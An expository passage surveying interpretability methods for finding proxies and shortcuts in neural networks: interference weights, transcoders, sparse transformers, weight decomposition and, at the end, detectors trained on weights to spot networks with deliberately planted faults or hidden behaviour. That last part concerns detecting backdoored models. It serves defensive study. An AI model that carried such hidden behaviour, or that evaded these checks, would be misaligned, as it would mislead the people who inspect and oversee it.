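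It also creates weights between unrelated features. Let A be wheels, B dog snouts and C bird feeders, and suppose the next layer has a car detector that should respond to wheels and ignore the other two. The three directions add up to zero, so the detector's weights from the three features must also add up to zero. If the weight from wheels is 1, the other two must add up to −1, so they can't both be 0. An even split makes each −0.5. These two weights are interference, because they result from features sharing units and not from any useful link. Someone who read them would correctly conclude that the network treats bird feeders as evidence against cars, but this doesn't make the network more accurate.

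Interference can also be positive, so a false connection can look like one feature supporting another. For example, when five features are evenly spaced in two dimensions, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.31.

### Weights between transcoder features

The usual remedy is to train a second network that separates the features. The sparse autoencoders that Flovik and others used on image models do this for the activations at one point in a network. They help less with tracing how one feature leads to another, because the layers in between still pass everything through shared units.

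A transcoder imitates a layer's computation instead of its activations. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between words or image patches, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is made of ordinary hidden units. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced the MLP with a wider network whose features are rarely active. Each feature has two lists of weights, an encoder that determines when it becomes active and a decoder that determines what it adds to the running total passed from layer to layer.

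The weight from an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is then the overlap between what *s* adds and what *t* responds to:

*w*(*s*, *t*) = decoder of *s* · encoder of *t*

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. The weight is the same for every input. On a particular input, *s* contributes its activation times this weight to *t*, just as last-layer features contribute to a class score.

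A cross-layer transcoder extends this by letting each feature add something at its own layer and at every later one. The weight then uses the sum of the decoders for all the layers between *s* and *t*. Suppose a graffiti feature adds (1, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 0.5) at the next, and a freight-car feature in a later layer has the encoder (0.8, 0.6). The total added is (1.5, 0.5), so the weight is 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. If the graffiti feature's activation is 2, it adds 3 to the freight-car feature's input.

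These weights leave out anything that attention carries from one image patch or word to another. The transcoder can also reach the right output through different steps from the original network's. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a network that solves a task in two steps and a cross-layer transcoder that reproduces its output in one. The post argues that training features to be rarely active encourages this, and that features in the middle layers tend to go missing. In a search for proxies, the missing feature could be the one that combines the cue with the intended feature.

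### Large weights that make predictions worse

Even a perfect list of features would not remove interference, because the features still pass through the same narrow running total. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest that interference "may be the fundamental bottleneck" in describing a whole model by its weights. In their more realistic toy networks, some of the false weights created by interference were as large as useful ones, which made interference more than a minor problem. In a simpler case, they trained two networks from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the false weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

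*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found the same problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights, trained on real text. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its running total has only 256 numbers. Writing out every weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs separately produced about 331 million weights.

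The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Tokens need no interpretation, so badly chosen features can't explain this example.

Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of each weight they examined. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much the model's error rises when the weight is removed. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The largest weights sometimes made sense. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to tokens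 in Arabic script.

Sorting by effectiveness worked much better than sorting by size. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the model's error by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for this error), from about 3.38. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but nearly half of a random sample also helped on average. If we counted only the weights with a statistically clear benefit, there would still be tens of millions to interpret in a single-layer model.

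A proxy would survive this kind of filtering. Using grass as a cue reduced ALVINN's error on its training images, so weights that carried the grass signal would have counted as helpful. Removing interference makes a network's weights easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide which of the remaining connections the designers intended.

*Sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoders* describes a different remedy, training the transcoder so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The author calls the preliminary results moderately encouraging.

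### Concept circuits in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng used the weights between features to look for proxies. They trained cross-layer transcoders on three kinds of vision transformer: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINO, which learned from unlabeled images; and a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. A few months earlier, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues had applied such transcoders to vision transformers in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026).

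Chen and colleagues calculate the weight between two features with the formula above. To reduce interference, they multiply it by how often the two features are active together:

corrected weight = *w*(*s*, *t*) × share of cases in which *s* and *t* are both active

Here is how the correction might work for a freight-car feature, with invented numbers:

| Earlier feature | Weight | Both active | Corrected weight |
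|---|---|---|---|
| Train wheels | 0.8 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Graffiti | 1.2 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Teapot | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.0015 |

The teapot has the largest weight but almost never appears with a freight car, so the correction moves it to the bottom. The corrected weights form what Chen and colleagues call a global concept circuit. Only the original weights are independent of the input, because the correction depends on which images the researchers use to count activations, although Chen and colleagues describe the circuit as input-independent.

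The correction also removes some connections that matter. If a feature for station platforms always switches the freight-car feature off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero however strong the effect. Turner and colleagues point out the same weakness in scores that count only active features, and for some weights they instead calculate the effect of removing the weight. Some of ALVINN's hidden units worked mainly by suppressing wrong answers, so a proxy could plausibly work by suppression too.

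To test the circuits, Chen and colleagues picked 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they took the ten earlier features with the largest corrected weights and fixed each one at its average activation, a form of ablation. They then repeated the test with features chosen in other ways. The figures are average accuracies:

| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
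| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Largest corrected weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Largest uncorrected weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The corrected weights clearly identify features that these models use, especially in CLIP. The uncorrected weights do little better than counting how often features are active together, which uses no weights. Each measure adds information the other lacks. Ablating random features raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

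The test also favours common features. A rare feature is inactive on most images and its average is close to zero, so ablating it by fixing it at that average changes almost nothing on those images and can't lower the accuracy much. The result is therefore good evidence about the strongest corrected connections, but weaker evidence about rare features, the ones Chen and colleagues later flag as proxies.

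### A rule that flags proxies

Their rule for finding proxies has three steps:

1. For a class such as "freight car", find the feature that most influences the class score. This is the target feature.
2. Collect images of the class from ImageNet and two other collections, and count how often each earlier feature is active in the same image as the target feature.
3. Flag an earlier feature as spurious if it has a high weight to the target but is rarely active with it.

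A feature that is often active with the target counts as causal if its weight is high. If its weight is low, it counts as non-discriminative, because it probably appears with other classes too.

Chen and colleagues show results for two classes in the ImageNet classifier. The rule flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, two of the proxies that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found from last-layer weights. This is an advance on methods that need labels for a suspected cue, because nobody had to specify which cues to look for, although a person still had to look at images to interpret each flagged feature. But the paper doesn't report how many other features the rule flagged or how many of those were false alarms.

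False alarms seem likely because interference fits the rule as well as proxies do. In the invented example, the teapot has a high weight and is rarely active with freight cars, so a rule that used uncorrected weights would flag it before graffiti. Chen and colleagues use corrected weights in their circuit, which would exclude the teapot. But the correction shrinks the weight of anything that is rarely active with the target, so graffiti also drops, from 1.2 to 0.12, and may no longer count as high. The two counts use different numbers of images, but a cue that is rare in one will usually be rare in the other.

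Measuring helpfulness, as Turner and colleagues did, could separate the two cases. A graffiti weight that training produced because graffiti often appears on freight cars should reduce the error on training images, while a teapot weight should increase it or make no difference. This would take a lot of computation in a large model, but it might be practical for a short list of flagged features.

The rule could also flag a legitimate part of an object that is seldom visible. For example, some school buses have a stop sign that folds out from the side, and most photographs would not show it extended. A feature for that sign could have a high weight to "school bus" but rarely be active at the same time, yet many designers would be happy for a classifier to use the sign.

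### Would the rule catch ALVINN's grass?

The opposite mistake, labeling a proxy as causal, is more serious. The rule would make this mistake with a proxy that appears in nearly every image of a class, because the proxy would have a high weight and nearly always be active with the target. For example, ALVINN's highway network relied on grass that was present throughout the stretch of road it was trained on. The rule would have labeled grass as an intended feature if it had been applied to that network with images from the same road.

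Chen and colleagues combine three image collections to avoid depending on the biases of one. This helps if a cue is common in one collection and rare in the others. It would not help much with the grass, because most highways have grass beside them. If one image in a hundred came from a bridge, grass would still be active in 99% of the images. To bring that below 20%, for example, more than four in five images would have to show a road without grass, and the sample would then be far from representative of highways.

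More useful data would include some roads without grass and keep them separate from the rest. Suppose there are 900 images of ordinary highway and 100 of bridges, with these invented shares of images in which each feature is active:

| Feature | Highway | Bridges | All images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Grass | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Grass and road both look reliable when the images are pooled. Only separate figures for each setting show that grass can be absent when the road is still present. Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar argument against shuffling data from different sources. A better rule might therefore flag features that have a high weight but whose presence varies a lot between settings.

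Counting whether a feature is active would still miss a cue that is always present but changes its meaning. ALVINN steered by the size of the grassy triangle, which such a count ignores. On a road where the verge widened, the grass feature would still be active in every image but would indicate the wrong steering direction.

Someone also has to collect the images of bridges, and can then measure the network's steering on them directly, as Pomerleau did with the guardrail images. The weights would be most useful earlier, when nobody knows which images to collect. A researcher could list the features with the highest weights and, for each one, look for images of the class that lack it. For a road follower, the list might include lines, grass and the edge of the pavement, and it would be much shorter than a list of everything that could differ between two roads. Chen and colleagues did not try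 this.

### Removing the background from a bird classifier

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a known proxy. They used Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier they trained on CLIP's last-layer activations correctly identified 98% of landbirds on land, but only 48% of waterbirds on land.

For this experiment, they used circuits for particular images, which depend on activations as well as weights. They found one set of features that influenced the classifier's answers on training images with water backgrounds, and another set for land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both sets described the bird and features in only one described the background, then fixed the background features at their average activations.

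| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active features removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| SpLiCE, with concepts chosen by hand | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The transcoder method raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23 points and beat SpLiCE, an earlier method in which people choose concepts to remove, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The transcoder method chooses features automatically, but it needs images sorted by background, so someone must already suspect that the background is a proxy.

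The results cover only landbirds and waterbirds on land backgrounds, and neither bird on water. Removing random features made the classifier more likely to answer "landbird", which raised its accuracy on landbirds and lowered it on waterbirds. The transcoder's figures moved the opposite way, as they would if the classifier had become more likely to answer "waterbird". The small drop in accuracy on landbirds suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy on landbirds over water would be a better check, because it would fall if the classifier had only become more likely to answer "waterbird" and rise if it had stopped using the background.

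### Describing a language model's features from its weights

In all of this work on images, someone has to look at pictures to learn what a feature means. Language models offer a possible way round this, because their inputs are tokens, which already have names. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed a method called WeightLens that describes transcoder features without collecting examples of text that activate them. It starts with the earliest layer and works forwards:

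1. Calculate the weight from every token in the vocabulary to the feature, and keep the tokens whose weights are far above the rest (at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model).
2. Calculate the weights from all features in earlier layers, keep those at least 3 standard deviations from the average, and add the tokens that already describe them.
3. Run each of these tokens through the model on its own, and keep only the ones that activate the feature.

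The last step is necessary because large weights also arise by chance. The transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, one of the three models in the study, have about 16,000 features per layer. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 22 features in each earlier layer would have weights more than 3 standard deviations above the average by chance. A feature in layer 12, which has twelve layers before it, would then have more than 260 false connections.

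One of Gemma's features responds to the word "all". Its largest direct weights come from the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a very large weight from a feature two layers earlier, whose own largest weights come from "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens discards the first three tokens and reaches the right description through the earlier feature. Its final check requires running the model, so it doesn't rely on weights alone, but it doesn't need a collection of text or another language model to write the descriptions.

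WeightLens produced a description that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For the features tested, these descriptions were generally about as good as, or better than, ones based on text that activated the feature. They more often specified clearly what would activate a feature, but they also more often left out other things that activated it.

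The method worked worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Many features there respond to a word only in a particular context, so no single token activates them, and their large weights include both relevant and irrelevant connections. Without the check, errors would also accumulate, because each layer's descriptions draw on those of earlier layers. GPT-2 did not show the same drop in its middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how Gemma and Llama represent word order, which makes the relation between weights and behaviour less direct.

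The check can reject real connections too. One Gemma feature responds to code that draws graphs, and it has a strong weight from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". Those words don't activate the later feature when they appear alone, so WeightLens drops them. It keeps the description "receptor", which activates the feature but doesn't show that the feature responds to code.

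WeightLens can also list the tokens that a feature makes the model more likely to produce. Running single tokens through the model can't confirm these effects, which could include connections like the one from "IN" to "utions".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' results suggest which proxies WeightLens could find, although they did not look for any. If a model that screened job applications relied on a single word, such as the name of a university, WeightLens might trace a feature behind the model's decisions to that word. WeightLens would be much less likely to find the shortcut that Shaib and colleagues studied, in which a model relied on a sentence's pattern of parts of speech, because no single word would activate a feature for the pattern.

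## Can a language model's weights be split into parts that make sense?

A transcoder describes a model through a second network, which may reach the right output by different steps than the model does. Researchers have also tried to interpret the weights themselves, either by training a model with so few connections that a person can follow them, or by splitting an ordinary model's weights into a sum of simpler parts. Both approaches have produced readable explanations of small models. Their usefulness for finding proxies depends on whether they can reveal a cue nobody was looking for, or only explain behaviour researchers chose in advance.

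### Training a model whose weights are mostly zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix (the grid of weights between one set of units and the next) and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that a unit in an ordinary model connects to thousands of others, while a unit in a sparse model connects to only a few dozen. The aim is to make it harder for the model to spread one feature over many units.

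The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model needed those units.

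One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. Near the input, one unit responds to any quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit without choosing the task first.

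### A bracket counter that measures density

Another task was to decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model has a detector for opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's activation over all the text so far. A later head compares this average with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above it.

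The average measures how densely brackets occur in the text, which is a good guide to nesting only if the texts have similar lengths. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Brackets closed | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
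| Long nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. The attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so the shortcut isn't unique to sparse training.

Bracket density is therefore a proxy for nesting depth. The researchers call the failure on long lists surprising, so they apparently weren't looking for it, which is good evidence that tracing weights can reveal an unsuspected cue. However, they had already chosen the task. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the simplified version add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task, so someone browsing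 the weights would probably have missed it.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open difficulty in November 2026. The method also takes human effort, about a day for each of the three circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand.

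They don't expect sparse models to ever match the efficiency of dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the activation of the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit in another task had a weaker effect.

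They suggest saving computing power by training such a bridged model only on inputs related to one concern, such as deception. That might make the method practical for larger models, but it would also limit the search to behaviour someone had already thought of.

### Circuits that show a shortcut the model doesn't use

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results on models trained on short stories, then tested whether the small circuits reflected what the full model did.

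One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the examples used to find the circuit always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule.

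Drori searched for a circuit 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. In 77 runs, the circuit was accurate enough on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of these circuits contained only the shortcut and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. Anyone who relied on one of them would report a proxy that the model doesn't use.

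The search could even find circuits for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, while choosing the right pronoun took about ten units. With so many units to choose from, a search can assemble a mechanism that the model never used in that form.

The problem may be worse in these experiments than in the original ones, because Drori set the removed units to zero instead of to their average values. This made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. The results cast doubt on the search for circuits, not on sparse training itself. The bracket finding is better supported because Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model fails as predicted.

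### Testing one weight at a time

In a July 2026 paper, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task. They asked of each weight in a sample whether a short description could say when it matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model and have it write up to 100 candidate descriptions. Each is a small program that marks positions in a text, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
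3. Score each description, keep the best, and score that one again on new text.

The score uses four measurements of the model's prediction error. *E*₀ is the error of the unchanged model, and *E*₁ is the error with the weight set to zero everywhere. *E*₂ is the error when the weight is active only where the description applies, and *E*₃ is the error when it is active only where the description does not apply.

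recovery = 1 − (*E*₂ − *E*₀)/(*E*₁ − *E*₀)

inverse = 1 − (*E*₃ − *E*₀)/(*E*₁ − *E*₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the error is 2.3400 normally and 2.3410 without the weight. Restoring the weight only at the described positions lowers the error to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only at the other positions lowers the error to 2.3408, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its description covers no more than half of the text. Without that limit, a description such as "every word" would get a perfect score.

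The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The robust rate counts only weights whose average score on ten further pieces of text was reliably above the threshold.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
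| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The top row is the model from Gao and colleagues, and the next two are a pair from Drori. The repeated tests changed the results most for the dense models, where nearly all the apparent successes disappeared. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the model's error passed. The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, so the order of the four models is better established than the exact rates.

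If a weight passes the test, we have a description of when it matters, but not of what it does. For example, if a weight mattered only after the word "nurse", the test wouldn't show whether it made "she" or "said" more likely. Someone looking for a proxy would still have to work out the weight's effect.

The new text also came from the same source as the old text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not establish whether a description that passed the test would hold for text from other sources.

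The descriptions rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so the test would be poorly suited to a cue like bracket density, which depends on all the text so far. But it can screen weights without anyone first specifying a behaviour to look for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used it to measure how many weights have a description, and did not look for proxies among them.

### Splitting an ordinary model's weights

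Individual weights in dense models almost never pass this test, but a dense model's weights might still be a sum of parts that make sense. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition).

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its output. Take the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 2). It is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

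- Part A measures the sum of the two inputs and adds twice that amount to the second output. Its rows are (0, 0) and (2, 2).
- Part B measures the difference between the two inputs and adds it to the first output. Its rows are (1, −1) and (0, 0).

For the input (3, 1), part A contributes (0, 8) and part B contributes (2, 0), which add up to the matrix's output, (2, 8). For the input (1, 1), part B contributes nothing, so removing it would not change the output. VPD relies on the idea that a network uses only some of its parts on any one input.

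A matrix has endless possible splits, most of them meaningless. VPD therefore trains the parts to have four properties:

- They add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix holds any difference, and training keeps it small.
- As few parts as possible matter on each input.
- The parts that don't matter on an input can be removed in any combination without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

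Requiring that parts be removable in any combination is stricter than requiring that they be removable together. For example, if one part raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged. A method that only tried removing them together could therefore conclude that neither matters, even though removing either one alone would change the score by 5.

To enforce this condition, VPD trains another network to estimate how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. The program may scale a part down to any level between its estimated importance and its full strength, so a part with importance 1 stays as it is and a part with importance 0 can be removed. During training, the program sometimes chooses these levels at random and sometimes searches for the levels that damage the output most, which is the adversarial ablation in the method's name.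 If the search finds levels that damage the output, training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates to reduce the damage.

Adversarial ablation addresses the weakness that Drori found in searches for small circuits. A circuit that works only because the search removed every competing part of the network would fail when some of those parts were restored.

### What VPD found in a small model

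Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, trained on varied text. They decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, and left out the table that represents the vocabulary. This produced about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token.

This made the model somewhat less accurate. The right-hand column below shows how far through its original training the model was when it had the same error.

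| Parts included | Prediction error | Equivalent training progress |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 or so parts per token therefore explain a much weaker model than the original. A proxy that improves predictions only slightly could be in what they leave unexplained.

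The parts were also only partly resistant to adversarial ablation. The predictions differed from the original predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence) after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and by 40 after 320 steps. The researchers wouldn't want complete resistance, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter, but they think much more resistance is achievable.

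VPD did better than transcoders on another test, which varied the number of parts available. A transcoder with more features available tends to split broad features into many narrow ones, so its list of features partly reflects how many the researcher allowed. The number of parts VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers raised the number available eightfold. A list that doesn't depend on this choice is a better starting point for anyone who wants to check every part.

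### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial ablation to search for the parts responsible and found 150. They traced the two strongest routes to the answer. One carries information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one part of the gender route changed the model's top answer to "his".

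A search without adversarial ablation found six parts, which nearly match those two routes. By themselves, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the complete model does. But when the adversarial search could bring back other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the small circuit leaves out whatever suppresses competing answers. The six parts give a simple explanation of the pronoun, but someone who read only those could miss a proxy among the other 144. The researchers didn't try to understand all 150. Even all 150 together don't capture everything, since the probability falls to 0.443 under the same kind of test.

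The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown" and found that the matching route was less specific to gender. Its parts were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six parts from the prince's circuit, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default unless something contradicts it.

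Nobody had specified that rule in advance, and it could matter in a sentence that doesn't reveal a person's gender. But the evidence comes from one pair of sentences and from the small circuits that failed the adversarial test, so the rule is a reasonable hypothesis to test on the complete model but not yet a confirmed proxy. The paper's other detailed case, closing an angle bracket, also began with a behaviour the researchers had selected.

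### Editing one part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also found several parts that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. To change the model's behaviour, they replaced the direction that one of these parts adds to the output with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

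The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights from examples. An adjustment trained on 947 examples affected other text less than the manual edit did, for the same success with emoticons. One trained on only ten examples did better than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had parts devoted to them, so the result may not carry over to features that are harder to separate.

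If it does, this kind of edit could help remove proxies. Someone who found a part that carried a grass signal could weaken it without collecting examples of roads without grass. They would still have to check that the part didn't also carry something useful. For example, one of the parts in the gender route responds to words about women but also to some scientific text.

### Reaching larger models

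*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) applies a similar method, called ASPD, to larger models. It links each part to a feature of the model's activations and switches the part on only when that feature is active. Training compares the parts' combined output with the output of the matrix itself, whereas VPD relies partly on the model's final predictions, many layers later.

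The largest model in the study was Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, but Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its matrices. To test whether the parts made sense, they gave a language model four passages where a part was active and one where a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model (one matrix each) | ASPD | VPD |
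|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

VPD did about as well as guessing on the two larger models. The developers of the rival method ran this comparison, but they also tried settings more favourable to VPD, and its results on those models stayed low.

Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't train its parts to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped these conditions because similar ones had mixed or harmful effects in related methods, though they think the condition on removal may still be valuable. Since the parts don't have to add up to the original weights, some of a matrix's weights could belong to no part, and a proxy stored there would not appear in the list of parts. The paper's main comparisons cover how interpretable and distinct the parts are and how precisely someone can edit them,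 but not how much worse the model predicts text when the parts replace the matrix.

The edits were still fairly imprecise. Removing the parts that most affected one chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B was 6.7 times as precise as removing random parts, but only about 5% of the resulting change in features was in the chosen one.

Cao and colleagues decomposed only one complete model, GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and has about 124 million weights. They split it into 442,368 parts and used these to study how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads produce "Mary", and ASPD produced parts that matched their account. The match is a useful check because the method had no information about the earlier findings, but it did not reveal a previously unknown cue.

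An independent search for proxies would have to cover far more parts. At one minute per part, a person would need over 7,000 hours to look at every part of GPT-2 small. A language model could do the first reading, as in the single-weight test, but its descriptions would need checking too.

The models in use in late 2026 are much larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, and OpenAI says only that its sparse models are "much smaller than frontier models". But GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 2,600 times as many as the decomposed model.

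## Can a program learn to spot faults from weights alone?

Few individual weights in an ordinary language model have a short, reliable description, but a program might still detect a fault by combining thousands of them. To build such a program, researchers train many networks, some sound and some with a planted fault, which is a shortcut or hidden behaviour trained in on purpose. They then train the program, called a detector, to tell the two groups apart from their weights, and test it on new networks. Detection doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights or run the networks on any inputs.

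To test this, Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, built a collection of networks using home computers lent by over 2,200 volunteers. Each network had 4,364 weights and imitated one of five simple machines. Each machine had normal networks and altered ones that gave wrong outputs in one rare situation. Clemens trained standard classifiers on the raw weights of 800 normal and 800 altered networks per machine. For three machines, the best classifier was right at least 99% of the time on other networks. For the other two, the best results were 71% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Clemens had no explanation for the 55% result.

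### The same network with its units in another order

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, which makes learning from weights harder. Suppose a road follower has one hidden unit for the lane line and another for the grass, and each unit passes its total on unchanged. If someone swaps the two units and moves their weights with them, the list of weights changes:

| Connection | Original | Units swapped |
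|---|---|---|
| Lane line to unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass to unit 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lane line to unit 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass to unit 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 1 to steering | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unit 2 to steering | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both networks steer by 0.5 times the lane signal plus 0.6 times the grass signal, so they behave identically on every road. But a detector that had learned to look for a large weight from grass to unit 2 would miss the second network's use of grass. When training starts from random weights, the same feature can end up in any position. ALVINN's four hidden units have 24 possible orders, and a layer of 256 units has more than 10⁵⁰⁰.

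One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before passing them to the detector. In the example, the four incoming weights become 0, 0, 1, 2 in both networks. However, sorting discards information about which units each weight connects.

Another remedy is to compare only networks that started from the same weights. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained two sets of 500 small image classifiers, each classifier on 25 classes chosen at random from 50. They trained a linear classifier to predict a network's training classes from its weights. It was 84% accurate when all the networks started from one briefly trained network, but 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when each started from its own random weights. A shared start probably keeps hidden units in similar roles, though Horwitz and colleagues doubt that reordering of hidden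 units is the only source of irrelevant differences between networks.

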